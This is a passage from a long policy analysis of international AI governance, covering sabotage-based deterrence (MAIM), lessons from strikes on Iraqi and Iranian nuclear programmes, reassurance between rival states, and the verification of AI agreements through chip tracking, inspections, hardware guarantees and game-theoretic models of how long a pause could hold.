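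Inspections would make the line easier to see, but the threat is supposed to produce the inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. The state could avoid this by threatening targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but that would be a kind of blackmail the essay considers unprecedented. The essay argues for an earlier line, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders could see this line more easily, but respecting it would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, so the leader would have to give up far more.

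A follower that sees a rival's project must also be able to disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. MIRI's essay replies that developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides without stopping either, though the writer admits that the sample is small.

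Delay may benefit China more than the essay allows. If the American lead is about seven months, sabotage that delayed American developers by eight months would eliminate it. But China would then be using sabotage to win the race, and have no obvious reason to stop once it was ahead. The two countries are also not equally vulnerable. The United States might be able to have China's rented compute switched off without attacking anything, whereas China would have to break into American data centres or bomb them.

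### Whether the leader would give way

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argued that even a credible threat might not deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as reasoning that the state would be about as badly off giving up the project voluntarily as losing it to sabotage, so it may as well try.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let finishing the project be worth 10 to the leader and holding back be worth 0. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *c* the additional damage the leader suffers if it does. The leader holds back only if

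*q* > 10/(10 + *c*)

If the leader loses only the project to sabotage, *c* is 0 and only certain failure will deter it. If it also loses equipment worth 1, *q* has to exceed 91%. If the attacker would also do further damage worth 10, a 50% chance is enough. This is why MIRI's essay expects states to rely on the wider hostilities at the top of the ladder, where the danger of war is greatest. A cautious government might give way at a lower *q* than this calculation implies, because it dislikes gambling with so much money, but one that believed its survival depended on winning might never give way.

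Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without deterring anyone. A leader that expects attacks must spend money and time on protection, and might choose slower but less alarming research methods. If it fortifies its data centres and rejects all talks, its rivals learn what it intends. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, arguing that sabotage can stop a state's project even if the state never learns who did it.

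Anonymity does matter if the purpose is to change the leader's behaviour. Training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But it also means that a leader whose training run fails may not realise the failure was a warning. If the leader then holds back, it can't tell whether the sabotage has stopped. A rival that gains from every month of American delay has reason to continue the sabotage even after the United States stops the project the rival objected to, and American officials would expect this. Schelling's condition that a threat must come with an assurance is therefore especially hard to meet. Inspections could help here too, by letting the follower distinguish a dangerous project from a chatbot service and sabotage only the dangerous project.

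Threats of sabotage could also lead to war. Rehman and colleagues worried that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early, and called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits an attempt to dominate the world better than an attempt to prevent one. They add that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is right, but a government that has prepared cyberattacks and told its rival to expect them will find it easier to act on a mistaken report.

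### What bombing did to two nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Supporters of the raid give it much of the credit for Iraq still having no bomb when it went to war with an American-led coalition in 1991. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, disagrees. She concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and that French engineers and international inspectors would have been watching it. The raid led to no talks with Israel, and Saddam Hussein afterwards backed a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. By one Iraqi account, its staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. Inspectors discovered its size only after the 1991 war.

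Iran is a more recent and better documented case. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States joined on 22 June, and the bombing ended on 24 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

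Just before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it. With further enrichment it would be enough for ten bombs, and the agency and Western governments believe most of it survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. But nobody outside Iran has been able to check. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 the two sides agreed on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

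American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. The war ended in June with a memorandum of understanding. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The head of the IAEA said the deal required access for inspectors, but Iran said its key sites would stay closed until there was a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

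Iran and the United States still had no final agreement in late November. Their talks had stalled over the enriched uranium, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage", and that Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. The next day the IAEA reported that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it held any uranium. Iran had declared the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran is thought to store its most highly enriched uranium.

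Military attacks did more damage to Iran's machines than any treaty had, and negotiations followed. But it is hard to credit the bombing alone for the memorandum, because Iran had also put pressure on the United States by closing the strait. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the November elections. The attacks also made the deal harder to finish. Iran told the IAEA in February that normal inspections were impossible while the threats continued. In PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report from Iranian state media, Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect. This is a convenient argument for a government that had obstructed inspectors for years before the attacks. But Iran was attacked twice while talks were scheduled or under way, so it has little reason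 to think that negotiating will protect it.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In AI, the chips would correspond to the centrifuges, and the trained models and research methods to the uranium. An attack could destroy the chips, but copies of a model would survive elsewhere, and the victim would probably hide its next data centre better. The comparison also fails because the balance of power is different. Israel and the United States attacked much weaker states, Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, China might have to attack the United States, which could retaliate far more severely than Iran could.

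### Promising not to exploit the lead

A leading state could instead try to make an attack seem unnecessary. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They call such a use "trampling". Hendrycks and Khoja had written that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never asked whether a state could earn that trust.

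The reassurance does not have to be complete, because a rival would be uncertain about much else. It might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or that the United States will be the one to get it. Suppose a preventive war would do China 10 units of harm, being trampled would do it 100, and an attack would be sure to succeed. China would then attack if it thought the chance of being trampled was above 10%.

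| Chance that AI can give a decisive advantage | Chance that the United States gets it | Chance that it would trample China | Overall chance | China attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% | Yes |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 9% | No |
| 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% | Yes |

In the first two rows, a modest improvement in China's view of American intentions prevents a war. In the third, where China is certain that the United States will get the advantage, the same improvement is far from enough. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why reassurance is more effective if it starts early. By the same logic, Americans who boast about approaching dominance make their own country less safe. Companies' boasts may have the same effect. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

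The difficulty is an extreme form of the commitment problem. What the United States does now may reveal little about what it would do once nobody could resist it, and its intentions may change with its presidents. Patell and Guest describe how a state can make a promise believable by accepting a disadvantage.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Why a rival may still doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands, such as a public promise | Later, if it breaks its word | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
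| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A state planning to trample its rivals would also pay |
| Instalment cost | Over time, whatever it does | The same |
| Reducible cost, such as assets held in escrow | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | The deposit may be small beside the gains from dominance |

Sunk costs work badly here. An expensive gesture is convincing only when an insincere state wouldn't make it. But an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, because it can then dominate everyone else, so it would spend at least as much to look harmless. Patell and Guest think escrow is more promising because the state loses its deposit only if it breaks its promise. They concede that governments have hardly any experience with such an arrangement and that the deposit might have to be enormous.

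The United States could also try to make trampling impossible. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, or chips could block certain dangerous abilities. But users regularly get models to do things developers have tried to prevent, so this would be a weak guarantee at present. An AI system that refused to design a weapon might still make scientific discoveries that helped people design one, or help build a successor that did not refuse. Blocking all of this would mean giving up much of what makes powerful AI valuable, and a leader willing to do that could probably have accepted a limit in the first place.

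China would also have to confirm that the systems it knew about had these restrictions, and that the United States was not training an unrestricted one in an undisclosed data centre. Patell and Guest expect American developers to resist giving a rival enough access to check either point, because the rival could use that access to learn how to build better models.

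## Why inspection can be harder to accept than the limit itself

A government can want a limit and still refuse the inspectors who would check it. In 1946, the American Joint Chiefs favoured international control of atomic energy but objected to foreigners in American plants. Coe and Vaynman think such refusals are the main reason arms control is so rare. They argue that fear of cheating cannot explain the rarity alone, because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect it. That leaves the question of why states so often refuse inspection.

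### Two states and the choice to open up

In their model, state B might build a new weapon and state A wants to prevent it. The two are dividing a set of disputed issues. In each period, A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or a matching build-up. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If B accepts, it can still invest secretly in the weapon. If the investment fails, B can try again in the next period. A may detect a failed attempt, and is more likely to if B is open to monitoring. A learns of a successful attempt at once, because B wants to use the weapon as leverage.

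Without a deal, B invests. It also refuses monitoring, because monitoring could show A how to beat it in a war or an arms race. B isn't trying to hide the investment, which A expects anyway. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding something forbidden.

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers it better terms in return. The simplest deal leaves B closed, and A relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Such a deal is possible only if

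δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The weight both states put on the next period, between 0 and 1 |
| λ | The chance that one period of investment produces the weapon |
| τ | The chance that A detects an investment that has not yet produced the weapon |
| *S* | What the deal saves the two states together: the value of all the disputed issues over time, 1/(1 − δ), minus what A and B would each get if the deal collapsed |
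| *k* | What one period of investment costs B |
| *W* | What B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon |
| *V* | What B gets if A catches it and the deal collapses |

The left side is what B risks by cheating. The part in square brackets is the chance that the deal ends, either because B gets the weapon and A finds out or because A detects the attempt first. *S* is the largest reward A could offer B for complying, because A would be better off dropping the deal than offering more. The right side is B's temptation, which is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of trying to get it.

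Suppose δ is 0.9, an attempt costs 0.2, the deal saves 1, and B would be better off by 5 with the weapon than if caught. A needs only a 20% chance of detecting an attempt that has a 10% chance of success, but a 72% chance if the attempt's chance of success is 20%. A may therefore need far better intelligence if B's chance of success rises slightly.

The monitoring a limit needs also depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance much less under the higher limit. The same reasoning favours AI limits that leave both sides with capable models, because a secret model slightly better than the legal ones would be worth less to a cheating state than the only powerful model in the world.

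### What an inspected deal requires

If A's own intelligence is too poor to detect cheating, B can allow inspections. These must reveal enough to deter B from cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. They must also reveal so little else that A would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which they call the security requirement. If each increase in transparency gives A a lot of military information, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

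The second requirement involves another commitment problem, this time for the inspecting state, A. It cannot credibly promise not to use what its inspectors saw. B can try to protect itself by expelling the inspectors before it arms, but A may already have learned enough to attack.

Coe and Vaynman also find that a deal is always possible when inspection reveals only whether B is complying, even if B could get a decisive weapon quickly and A would be slow to respond. With good enough monitoring, A would know about any cheating as soon as it began, so it would be no worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of racing in the meantime. This is encouraging for AI, where people worry about sudden advances, but it depends on a kind of monitoring that nobody has yet built.

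### Iraq, Britain and the missile factories

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programmes that no longer existed. American intelligence agencies could not have established on their own whether the programmes had stopped. They had missed much of Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 war, and inspectors learned the extent of the biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

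Saddam had good reason to fear the inspectors. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The worst disputes were over his palaces and the security office that guarded him. He lived in the palaces but might also have hidden weapons work there, and the security office had concealed the weapons programmes. Tapes captured after the invasion record him and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it was hiding weapons.

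Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse and there would have been no war. The first claim is plausible, but the second goes further than the evidence, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on aircraft. Allied inspectors had done this in defeated Germany, and Britain and France thought it had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty wrote that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers especially feared France would learn that Britain could not keep its promise to defend France against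 Germany. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

British ministers were hiding weakness, as Soviet leaders had reason to do in 1946. A state that is ahead may instead be hiding the source of its strength. In the 1980s, in the first round of talks on the missiles that the INF Treaty later banned, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to study American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and decided they could not accept their own proposal.

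The negotiators solved the problem by asking for less. The United States proposed continuous inspection at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a similar device, a detector that could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to cover up waste and incompetence.

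### What the model leaves open about the leader

These cases show that inspection can block a deal that both sides want. They are much weaker evidence about whether leaders want a deal. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody has measured how much of that spending resulted from fear of inspection.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, arming costs money and earns none, so a deal always saves something that the two sides can share. They argue that even a government that believes in superiority should therefore prefer to get it through an agreement, which costs less. This argument fits missiles better than frontier AI, because American companies sell the AI they build and would lose revenue under a limit. If the race is worth more to the leader than any deal the follower would accept, better inspection cannot make a deal possible.

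A state that leads in a technology will reject a limit if it wants to keep its lead or if it fears inspectors, and an outsider may be unable to tell which reason applies. One test is to offer the state a limit that needs little or no inspection. Truman's advisers rejected such a limit in 1952, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, so inspection was not what stopped them. President Trump's remarks on AI also suggest that inspection is not the main obstacle, since he gave the American lead as his reason for avoiding guardrails and did not mention verification.

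### Telling military from civilian uses

How much inspection a limit needs depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and sorts them by two properties.

Two features of a technology affect how hard inspection is to accept. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This is easier if the two versions look different, engineers develop them differently, armies deploy them in recognisable patterns, and converting one into the other takes a long time. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is found everywhere, inspectors will also see other weapons that depend on it, equipment kept at the same bases, and trade secrets.

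| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft and tanks: deals with no inspectors or tightly restricted ones |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear material and chemical weapons: deals with intrusive inspectors | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: almost no deals |

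The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. States let them in because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspections reveal little about either. West German officials complained in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspections for industrial espionage, but they did not expect it to learn about anything beyond the nuclear industry. They also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it knew West Germany had no bomb.

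Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell the "dead zone". Satellites moved into it in the 1970s, as they took on more military and commercial tasks and as spacecraft became able to dock with one another, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans could find no way to prove the Shuttle harmless, and three rounds of talks failed. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe treat it as support for their argument because it could not be verified, but it is also an exception to the rule that such agreements do not happen.

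They expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. The difference between a military system and a civilian one will be deep in its code, and armies and companies will use AI for so many things that inspecting the code could expose much else. This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, and they left out technologies that only support other weapons, such as microprocessors.

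The forecast is convincing for a ban on military AI but less so for a limit on all large training runs, which inspectors could check without determining what a model was for. The American plan of 1946 took the same approach to nuclear plants. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but ruinously expensive. A cap on frontier training would cost less, but inspectors would still be working among a country's most valuable commercial and military secrets.

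States can also change how easily others can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the missile talks in 1972, after an attempt had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the missiles themselves. By 1972 the Soviet Union kept its military missiles in silos and launched larger civilian rockets from well-known open pads, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. A government that wanted an AI agreement could likewise keep military work out of its commercial data centres. It could then let inspectors into those centres more safely, though the other side would wonder about its other data centres.

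Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with AI instead of what they build. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions is one such restriction. Under this approach, a rival can respond to a violation only after it has done its damage. That may be tolerable for a drone strike, but less so for a system that could give one state a decisive lead.

### What an AI inspector would have to establish

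*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four claims that a state would have to prove: that its declared models and their outputs were produced in the way it says, that those models pass whatever tests the agreement requires, that its known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that it has no hidden data centres. Large-scale work here means thousands of advanced chips running for several months. A state that wanted to cheat would do so on the claim its rival could check least well, so strong evidence for the other three is not enough.

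| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a chip registry | How many chips a state admits to having, and where | The size and location of data centres | Needs little new technology |
| Inspectors and cameras | That declared chips exist and stay in place | Site layout and security | Could start once states gave access |
| Records of training, partly re-run | That the declared work really took place | Models, code and data | Needs computers that both sides trust |
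| Sensors and network taps | Whether activity matches the declared work | Little from power meters, much more from taps | Needs years of development |
| Security hardware on or beside the chip | What the chip ran; some versions can also block forbidden work | Potentially everything, or control of the chip | Basic versions exist, but none that rivals could trust |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Whatever the spies find | In use for other weapons |
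| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Whatever staff know | Needs little preparation |

### Finding the chips

The simplest checks concern where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes how inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. The report recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips and a hidden building may be hard to find. A registry of chips would have gaps from the start, since smugglers have already hidden some.

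A chip could also report its location. It would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would set a limit on its distance from each server. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This would reveal only a rough location, without visits from foreign inspectors. But the method relies on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect the key from a determined government.

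A state that has considered sabotaging its rival's AI could use even a plain list of data centres to choose targets, and inspectors' visits would keep the list up to date. Threats of sabotage are supposed to make inspection more acceptable, but in Coe and Vaynman's model they also make it more dangerous to the inspected state, so the two policies may work against each other.

Without cooperation, a state has to rely on intelligence, which is still imprecise for AI. The satellite study of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia left an uncertainty of about 100,000 H100s, many times the few thousand chips that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale. Governments have better sources than satellite pictures of cooling units, but those sources would need to be much better.

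### Learning what the chips did

An inspector who knows where the chips are still cannot tell whether they were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. One proposal is to audit chip time. The data centre keeps records of everything its chips did, the inspector re-runs a random sample of the work to see whether the results match, and the verified work has to account for nearly all the available time.

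Small errors add up too. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95% of their time over three months. The unexplained 5% equals 500 chips running the whole time, which is too few for a large training run by Baker and colleagues' definition. Twenty such data centres would leave the equivalent of 10,000 chips unexplained. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government trying to evade a limit would spread its work over many smaller sites, and that inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small ones.

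Re-running the work is also risky for the inspected state, because whoever does it needs the code, the data and often the model. A stolen copy of a model works as well as the original, whereas a nuclear inspector cannot leave with a warhead. The usual answer is to do the checking on a small group of computers that both sides have examined and guard together. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it among the things still to be built.

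Some checks don't require inspectors to read any code. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections inside it and a very slow one to the outside, fast enough to send answers to users but too slow to join a large training run. Inspectors could check this by examining the cables. This is the closest AI equivalent to the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, and Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing equipment. It could become less reliable if developers learn to train models with less communication between chips.

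Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a company can commit to a particular model and later prove cryptographically that this model gave a certain answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as the answer itself. Proving every answer would take far too much computing, but proving one in a thousand would add only 7 to 10% to the computing needed for the answers. The proof identifies the model that answered, but it cannot show that the company has no other model.

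It also would not show that the model is safe. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. Two governments could agree on how many chips a model used and still disagree about whether it was dangerous. For now, this favours limits on things inspectors can count.

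### Hardware that reports on its owner

The most ambitious proposal, described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), is to seal a small extra processor in with each AI chip. The processor could confirm what the chip had done or stop it from breaking an agreed rule, and it would disable itself if somebody tampered with the seal. In principle, it could report that a state had complied and reveal nothing else. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible in that case.

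Both sides would first have to trust the device. Chinese officials already feared tampering with the H200 chips they were offered, and a processor that can switch off a chip would worry them far more. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals design it together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, they suggest that each side build its own version, with the device working only when the two versions agree. Each side could also make the protective casing for the other's chips, since it would want that casing to be strong.

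They would then have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one finished device in a thousand. If somebody had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100, the chance falls below 10%. A state would need many altered devices to train a large model in secret, so sampling gives some protection against that. It gives much less protection against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to copy a model.

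In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. Baker and colleagues were more cautious in 2025. They could imagine a solution to every problem they found, but expected that states could get around the technical methods until engineers made substantial progress.

### Asking people

Whistleblowing requires no new hardware, and any of the many engineers on a large secret project might report it. Baker and colleagues propose confidential channels used only to report violations, and interviews in which inspectors look for inconsistencies. They admit that nobody knows how well this would work, since it depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. It would probably work better in the United States, where AI employees already speak to reporters, than in China, where the state could treat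 a report to foreign inspectors as espionage.

This difference in openness also shaped the Cold War. The United States thought the Soviet Union could learn a great deal from American newspapers and public debate, so it pressed for inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. The positions in AI may be less simple. China is the more closed country, as the Soviet Union was, but the United States has the more advanced models, and its companies have more to lose from letting a foreign expert into their facilities.

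An outside body could reduce the problem by telling each government only whether the other had complied. Coe and Vaynman note that both governments would have to believe the body was impartial and free of spies. That is hard to believe after American spies worked among the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s.

Verification methods that are nearly ready can show where chips are and roughly how many a state has. Most methods that could show what the chips are doing without revealing the models will take longer to develop. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to limit visible things, as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did. It could limit the number of chips in a data centre or the connections between them, but developers could still get more out of the same chips.

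### A discovery that is hard to show to a rival

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies reported them to the American government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate danger to the public.

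Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces a warning that the National Security Agency issued three days earlier. The agency urged operators of sensitive American systems to move faster to newer encryption, and said that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real.

If American negotiators cited this discovery to persuade China that both countries should slow down, China would want proof, and the best proof is a working attack. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about earlier findings, explains that a complete attack is very easy to verify because its discoverers can send anyone the code to try. But a rival that received the code would have the weapon. It could start decrypting messages it had already stored, and no later agreement could take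 the knowledge back.

The United States could prove less than that by decrypting a test message chosen by China, which would show that an attack existed without showing how it worked. Google used a more elaborate method to support its estimate, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), of what a quantum computer would need to break a widely used form of encryption. It published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* describes this as a way to let outsiders check the result while keeping the quantum circuits secret. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, the secrecy nevertheless backfired.

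Even a perfect proof of this kind reveals that a flaw exists. A researcher who knows that a particular code has a flaw will search harder than one who only suspects it, and the joint statement did not say which codes were affected. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail, but neither threatened any system then in use.

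An AI agreement could run into this problem even if nobody planned to discuss cryptography. Foreign inspectors testing an unreleased American model for dangerous abilities might see it produce the attack. A sealed test that reported only a pass or a fail would protect the method, but China would learn from a fail that American models could break codes, and perhaps that its own messages were no longer safe. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to their discovery by tightening security around their most capable models, the ones inspectors would most need to examine.

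## How long an AI agreement could hold, and on what terms

Inspectors who uncover a secret AI project are useful only if other states still have time to respond. The response window is the period after a rival starts to cheat during which a state can still restore its position. If the window is too short, even a state that wants an agreement cannot safely keep one.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this window for a pause in frontier AI. The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Both stop developing more capable systems but continue their safety research, and each worries that the other will secretly resume development.

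### What happens when the leader stops

The follower in the model advances partly through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up knowledge the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower soon has little left to learn from it and has to rely on its own research.

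Let *a* be the speed of the follower's own research, *G* the gap when the leader stops, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The time the follower needs to catch up is

*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

Suppose the leader pauses, and a follower six months behind has been keeping pace by getting 80% of its progress from diffusion. The follower would need 30 months to close the gap through its own research alone, or about 12 months with diffusion, which is strong at first and then fades. A follower that had kept pace without any diffusion would need only six. A paused leader can therefore stay ahead for much longer than its initial lead time, but only if the follower has been relying on diffusion.

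tilmanr and Schaeffer wanted to measure this dependence. Anthropic attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to the Chinese developers' talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. Only distillation would contribute less during a pause, since the developers would still have their talent and smuggled chips. Gan's main example puts the initial share of diffusion at 81%. Gan did not measure this figure, but calculated how much diffusion would produce the six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time taken from the AI Futures Project.

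### Why the window shrinks

During a mutual pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause therefore has the same models as on the first day but far more chips to improve them with.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it |
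|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

Anyone who compared only the two countries' models would miss this change. The change also makes a fixed standard for inspectors go out of date. If the follower began cheating on the first day, inspectors could take up to a year to catch it, but if it began at month 12, it would be ahead before month 21, less than nine months later.

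The last column of the table measures monitoring by the rate at which inspectors would be expected to discover a project under way. At a rate of 0.032 a month, they would take about 31 months on average to discover one. Whether detection this slow would deter states depends on what each state stands to gain.

### When cheating stops paying

Gan assumes that each state values survival at 1 and full control over AI at another 4, and that the two states share control equally unless one breaks away and the other does not respond.

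| Outcome for one state | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival keeps waiting | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A state that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does, it restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, and the cheat also gets 1.0. Honesty is worth 2.5, so cheating is no longer the better choice once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

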